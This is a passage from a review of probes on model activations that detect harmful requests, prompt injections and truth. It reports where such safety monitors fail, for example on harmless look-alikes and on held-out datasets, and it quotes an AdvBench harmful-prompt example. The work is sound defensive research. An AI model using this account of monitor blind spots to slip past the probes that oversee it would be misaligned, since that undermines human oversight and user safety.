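| tastes sweet | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.72 |
| made of wood | 0.46 | 0.48 | 0.50 |
| dangerous | 0.39 | 0.45 | 0.51 |
| average of all 278 | 0.47 | 0.48 | 0.50 |

Swin-V2 does much better on sweetness, which an image model can't taste, than on wood, which is often visible. Oneata and colleagues point out that sweet things are all food, and that image models recognise food easily. An untrained image network with random weights still scored 0.15 on average, which shows how easy it is to beat random guessing on such lists.

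They also tested the suspicion across all the properties by comparing the probe's score on each property with the share of that property's positive examples that belong to a single broad category. The correlation was between 0.41 and 0.59 for the trained models. At 0.59, differences in this share account for about a third of the variation in scores between properties.

The measure captures only part of the category bias. Oneata and colleagues say it shows how precise a category rule would be, but the share of positives inside a category is the rule's recall. Suppose a list has 300 animals, including all 30 things on the list that eat grass. The measure then takes its highest value, 1, but the rule "it's an animal" has a precision of 0.10 and an F1 of 0.18. THINGS sorts its concepts into categories, so one could calculate the category-only baseline for each property and compare it with the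 probe's score.

Some errors seem to come from category rules. In a small sample of predictions, all four models classified the kangaroo as having four legs and the ski as not wooden. The two image models also classified a tablecloth as having four legs, probably because photographs usually show tablecloths on tables. Pictures, like sentences, can lead a model to attribute a property to whatever often appears with it.

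## Probes of large language models whose negatives come from another source

Researchers also train probes to detect properties of whole texts, such as whether a request is harmful or a statement is true. As a language model processes a text, each layer computes a long list of numbers, called activations, for every word or word fragment. A probe takes one of these lists, or a combination of several, as its input instead of a word vector.

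These studies often take their positives and negatives from different datasets. Harmful requests commonly come from AdvBench, which has prompts such as "Suggest methods for obtaining and using firearms illegally", and harmless ones from Alpaca, a collection of everyday instructions such as "Give three tips for staying healthy". Differences in topic and phrasing between the datasets then predict the label, as category did for the red fruits and garden plants.

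### Harmless requests with harmful phrasing

In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) tested whether probes rely on such differences. They paired harmful datasets, including AdvBench and HarmBench, with harmless ones, including Alpaca and Dolly, a similar collection. They trained probes on the last layer of several Gemma, Llama and Qwen models. On unseen prompts from the same pair of datasets, the probes' accuracy was above 98 per cent. Naive Bayes classifiers, which only counted words and short word sequences, got 84 to 100 per cent right, and most scored above 95.

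Wang and colleagues then tested the probes on new negatives. They had GPT-4o replace the harmful words in each harmful prompt but keep its grammar and length, so a question about making a bomb became one about making bread. They also had GPT-4o rephrase these harmless versions. The table shows the percentage of prompts that probes trained on AdvBench and Alpaca classified correctly.

| Model | Original prompts | Harmless, same phrasing | Harmless, rephrased |
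|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, 4B | 99.0 | 24.4 | 82.7 |
| Llama 3.1, 8B | 99.5 | 20.6 | 96.0 |
| Qwen 2.5, 14B | 99.5 | 26.4 | 99.8 |

Across all the datasets in this test, the probes flagged 63 to 92 per cent of the harmless versions of the requests as harmful before rephrasing. Wang and colleagues conclude that the probes had learned phrasing and trigger words instead of harmfulness.

However, some of the new negatives are odd. The instructions to GPT-4o were to use words that sound or look like the originals, for example by replacing "launder money" with "lauder clothes". Rephrasing may have turned odd sentences into ordinary ones, which could explain part of the recovery in the last column.

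Wang and colleagues also argue that the models understand harmfulness and that the probes fail to use this knowledge. When they asked three models directly to classify the prompts, each was correct on at least 96 per cent of the prompts in every dataset. But these were the original prompts from Alpaca, Dolly, AdvBench and HarmBench, so a model that classified them only by topic would also have done well.

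In another test in the same study, Wang and colleagues ran trained probes on harmful datasets absent from training, and accuracy fell to between 0 and 43 per cent. All the prompts in this test were positives, so the errors were missed harmful requests rather than false alarms. A probe could fail this way even after training on well-matched negatives, because the new positives differ from the old ones. The original negatives may have contributed by letting the probe learn only what was peculiar to one harmful dataset, but the test cannot show how much.

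### A dataset-only baseline

Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, examined a larger collection of prompts, 105,000 from 18 datasets of harmless prompts and attacks on language models. After Fomin merged two closely related datasets, six of the remaining 17 contained only malicious prompts, five contained only harmless ones, and six contained both. A classifier trained to identify a prompt's dataset from a model's activations was right 89 per cent of the time, or 97 per cent with a different encoding of the activations.

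The category-only baseline applies here, with each dataset as a category. Going by Fomin's counts, a classifier that always gave each dataset's more common label would get about 90 per cent of the prompts right. Most of these studies report AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen positive scores higher than a randomly chosen negative. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.50, while scoring each prompt by the share of malicious prompts in its dataset would give about 0.97.

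Fomin's probe of Llama 3.1 reached an AUC of 0.996 when every dataset appeared in both the training and test data. When Fomin held out each dataset in turn, the AUC fell to 0.912. The drop ranged from 8 to 17 points across the four models tested.

Biased negatives cannot account for the whole drop. Half the prompts in one dataset are malicious, so knowing that a prompt belongs to it doesn't help predict its label. But accuracy on this dataset was 94.5 per cent when the probe was trained on it and 69.1 per cent when it was not. The probe had presumably learned how malicious and harmless prompts differ in that dataset. Fomin also identified 14 features of the activations whose usefulness depended on particular datasets, but removing them changed the AUC by only 0.1 points, so Fomin does not claim that these shortcuts cause the gap.

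The probe did better on held-out harmless datasets than on malicious ones, getting 83 to nearly 100 per cent of the prompts right in the five harmless datasets and 43 to 99 per cent in the six malicious ones. Replacing one collection of ordinary requests with another is therefore a weak test for biased negatives. A stronger test uses harmless requests that resemble the harmful ones.

### Harmful and harmless requests on the same topic

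In *The Entanglement Wall*, Schwarz (2026) compared a broad test with a stricter one. For each of five models, Schwarz built a probe from the difference between the model's average activations on 100 AdvBench prompts and on 100 Alpaca prompts. The broad test used other AdvBench prompts and the harmless half of XSTest, which contains prompts with alarming words, such as a question about how to kill a Python process (a running program). The stricter test used 70 pairs of requests on the same topic. In each pair, one request sought help with a harmful action and the other with legitimate work, such as analysing malware for an authorised investigation.

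| Classifier, trained on AdvBench and Alpaca | AUC, broad test | AUC, same-topic pairs |
|---|---|---|
| probes of five models | 0.996–0.999 | 0.701–0.860 |
| two word- and character-count classifiers | 0.976–0.987 | 0.535–0.567 |

Both members of each pair were new to the probe, so the lower AUC could come from the positives, the negatives or both. At a threshold chosen to catch about 95 per cent of AdvBench prompts, the probes flagged 94 to 100 per cent of the harmful requests in the pairs, but also 69 to 99 per cent of the harmless ones, so almost all the errors at this threshold were on the negatives. Other classifiers that Schwarz trained on the same activations flagged at most 21 per cent of the harmless requests but only 20 to 67 per cent of the harmful ones, so the change in the positives mattered for them as well.

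The 250 harmless XSTest prompts were easy negatives in the broad test, although they are full of alarming words. Simple counts of words or characters separated them from AdvBench almost perfectly. XSTest also contains 200 harmful prompts written to match the harmless ones. When *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (Tsatsos, 2026) used these as the positives, the best text-only classifier reached an AUC of only 0.73. The two classifiers had different training data, but the contrast suggests that how hard negatives are depends on the positives they are paired with.

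Schwarz's results also show that the activations contained more than the original probes had learned. Classifiers trained on some of the same-topic pairs and tested on the others reached 0.980 to 0.995 in the three models. But word-count classifiers trained in the same way reached about 0.95. Language models had written the pairs to a fixed recipe, so the wording probably still revealed many of the labels.

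Tsatsos found a clearer advantage for probes over a text-only classifier. Probes trained on four models scored 0.88 to 0.93 on types of XSTest prompt that were missing from their training data, compared with 0.73 for the text-only classifier.

This advantage shrank on prompts from OR-Bench, a benchmark by other authors of toxic requests and harmless requests that sound harmful. The probes scored 0.67 to 0.84, and the text-only classifier scored 0.64. At their default threshold, the probes flagged 29 to 42 per cent of the harmless requests that sound harmful, but at most 3 per cent of ordinary Alpaca instructions. Training the probes on one set of matched negatives was not enough for them to handle near misses from another source.

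Other differences between the datasets also affected the result. A threshold that caught 90 per cent of XSTest's harmful prompts caught only 19 to 34 per cent of OR-Bench's toxic ones. Some apparent mistakes may be labelling errors, since the OR-Bench labels come from the benchmark's own moderation process.

### Rebuilding the negatives of an injection probe

Kale and Vishwanath (2026), in *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection*, changed the negatives in a probe's training data and measured the effect. The probe has to recognise when an AI agent has just read a prompt injection, which is an instruction that an attacker places in material the agent will read, such as an email, to make it do something its user didn't ask for.

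The usual positives are the moments right after an agent reads an injection. The negatives are other moments in the same conversations, so they differ from the positives in position and in how much text the agent has just read. Kale and Vishwanath trained a classifier on seven numbers describing only position and text length. In simulated applications that also appeared in training, its AUC was 0.96 to 0.98, almost as high as that of the probes. When the negatives were instead the same moments in conversations without an injection, its AUC fell to between 0.65 and 0.75.

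They then added two kinds of matched negative to the training data. A clean twin is the same moment in the same task without the injection. A look-alike contains a harmless notice in the format of an attack. They also added some positives and more moments from clean conversations. The table gives median results across six open models, for the applications seen during training. Harmless instructions, such as a request to bring a laptop to a workshop, appeared only in testing.

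| Classifier and training data | AUC against clean twins | Clean twins flagged | Look-alikes flagged | Harmless instructions flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| standard probe, standard data | 0.87 | 80% | 98% | 90% |
| logistic regression, standard data | 0.92 | 59% | 95% | 81% |
| logistic regression, expanded data | 0.98 | 17% | 11% | 33% |

The middle row separates the effect of the classifier from that of the data. Changing the classifier reduced false alarms on clean twins from 80 to 59 per cent, and the new data then reduced them to 17 per cent. Results on look-alikes improved almost entirely because of the new data.

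Kale and Vishwanath added no more than 584 clean twins and 584 look-alikes to each model's training set, which already had at least 12,000 negatives. In a separate comparison, adding only the twins cut false alarms on twins from 57 to 22 per cent, while adding the same number of clean moments from other positions cut them only to 45 per cent. This agrees with Kumar and colleagues' proof for word lists, which suggested that a few negatives close to the positives can matter more than many easy ones.

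The improvement was partly limited to the formats and applications used in training. When Kale and Vishwanath put harmless notices into two attack formats for which they had added no look-alikes, the new probe still flagged 49 per cent of them, down from 92. In new applications, it flagged only 6 per cent of clean twins and 10 per cent of look-alikes, but it caught attacks better than the standard probe only on some models. Some of its success in familiar applications may also come from the benchmark's use of the same attacker account throughout each application.

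### Hard negatives in AxBench

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared methods for detecting concepts, using two Gemma 2 models and sets of 500 concepts. For each concept, a method could train on 72 positive and 72 negative texts. GPT-4o mini wrote the positives, with instructions to include the concept. The Gemma model wrote the negatives, in response to instructions unrelated to the concept. A classifier could therefore get some of the labels right by recognising which model wrote a text.

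The test data also include hard negatives, which Wu and colleagues produced in three steps:

1. List phrases related to the concept.
2. Keep those with more than one meaning.
3. Have GPT-4o mini write a text that uses a phrase in a sense unrelated to the concept.

For a concept such as "rivers", a text about a bank that lends money would be a hard negative. GPT-4o mini wrote both the positives and the hard negatives, so a classifier that only recognises its writing would also fail on the hard negatives.

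The average AUC was 0.940 for a linear probe and 0.914 for a word-count classifier. Both scores combine easy and hard negatives, but *Retrieval is Enough* (2026) reports separate scores against hard negatives for other methods on ten AxBench concepts. An "activation oracle", a language model trained to answer questions about activations, scored 0.877 against all negatives but 0.756 against the hard ones. The score fell less, from 0.892 to 0.856, for a method that gives an AI agent tools for examining activations. There were only two to eight hard negatives per concept, so the scores against them are rough. Hard negatives made up only about 12 per cent of the negatives, so even a large failure on them would barely have lowered the overall score.

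### Truth probes and negation

A related problem arises when all the statements used to train a truth probe have the same grammatical form. If the true statements are like "Paris is in France" and the false ones are like "Paris is in Japan", the probe could learn which words usually go together rather than which statements are true. Testing it on "Paris is not in France", which is false but contains the same associated words, can reveal this.

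In 2023, Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann argued that truth probes fail to generalise to negated statements. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) questions this conclusion and suggests that the outcome depends more on the language model than on the probe. The paper trains probes on affirmative statements and tests them on negated statements on the same topic. But it counts any AUC above 0.5 as successful generalisation, so a probe only slightly better than guessing would pass.

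A probe's results also depend on which layer it reads. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) compares two directions in a model's activations. One separates true from false affirmative statements but gives the opposite answers for negated ones, while the other works for both. At layer 7, the direction that fails on negation accounted for about 38 per cent of the truth-related variation, and the general one for about 10 per cent. By the middle layers, the general direction was stronger. A model may therefore represent truth more generally in later layers even if a probe fails on negated statements at an early one.

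### When a biased probe may be good enough

A probe that relies on a shortcut may still be useful if the texts it sorts resemble its training data. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) cites studies in which probes reliably detected high-stakes conversations and deceptive intent, often earlier and more efficiently than classifiers that take the text as input. According to Kale and Vishwanath, Anthropic already runs injection probes across many of its products. When a probe only selects texts for a slower second check, a false alarm takes extra time but doesn't block anything.

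Kale and Vishwanath's own results support this defence. They set each probe's threshold to flag 1 per cent of normal traffic in each new application. The standard probe then caught 87 per cent of the attacks that had fooled the agent, compared with 74 per cent for the probe trained on matched negatives, at a similar false-alarm rate. The threshold was strict enough to leave most clean twins unflagged, so the shortcut caused little harm.

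With the default threshold, the shortcut caused many false alarms. Kale and Vishwanath calculated how many of a million texts in familiar applications each probe would send to the second check, assuming that 1 per cent contained attacks. The standard probe would send 315,000 and the new probe 74,000. At most 3 per cent of the texts flagged by the standard probe could be real attacks, compared with 14 per cent for the new one.

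Good performance on familiar traffic doesn't show that the activations encode the property, and a useful probe could raise many more false alarms if its users change. Tsatsos's probes would rarely flag someone asking for health tips, but they would flag about a third of the harmless requests from someone whose work regularly involves dangerous-sounding subjects.
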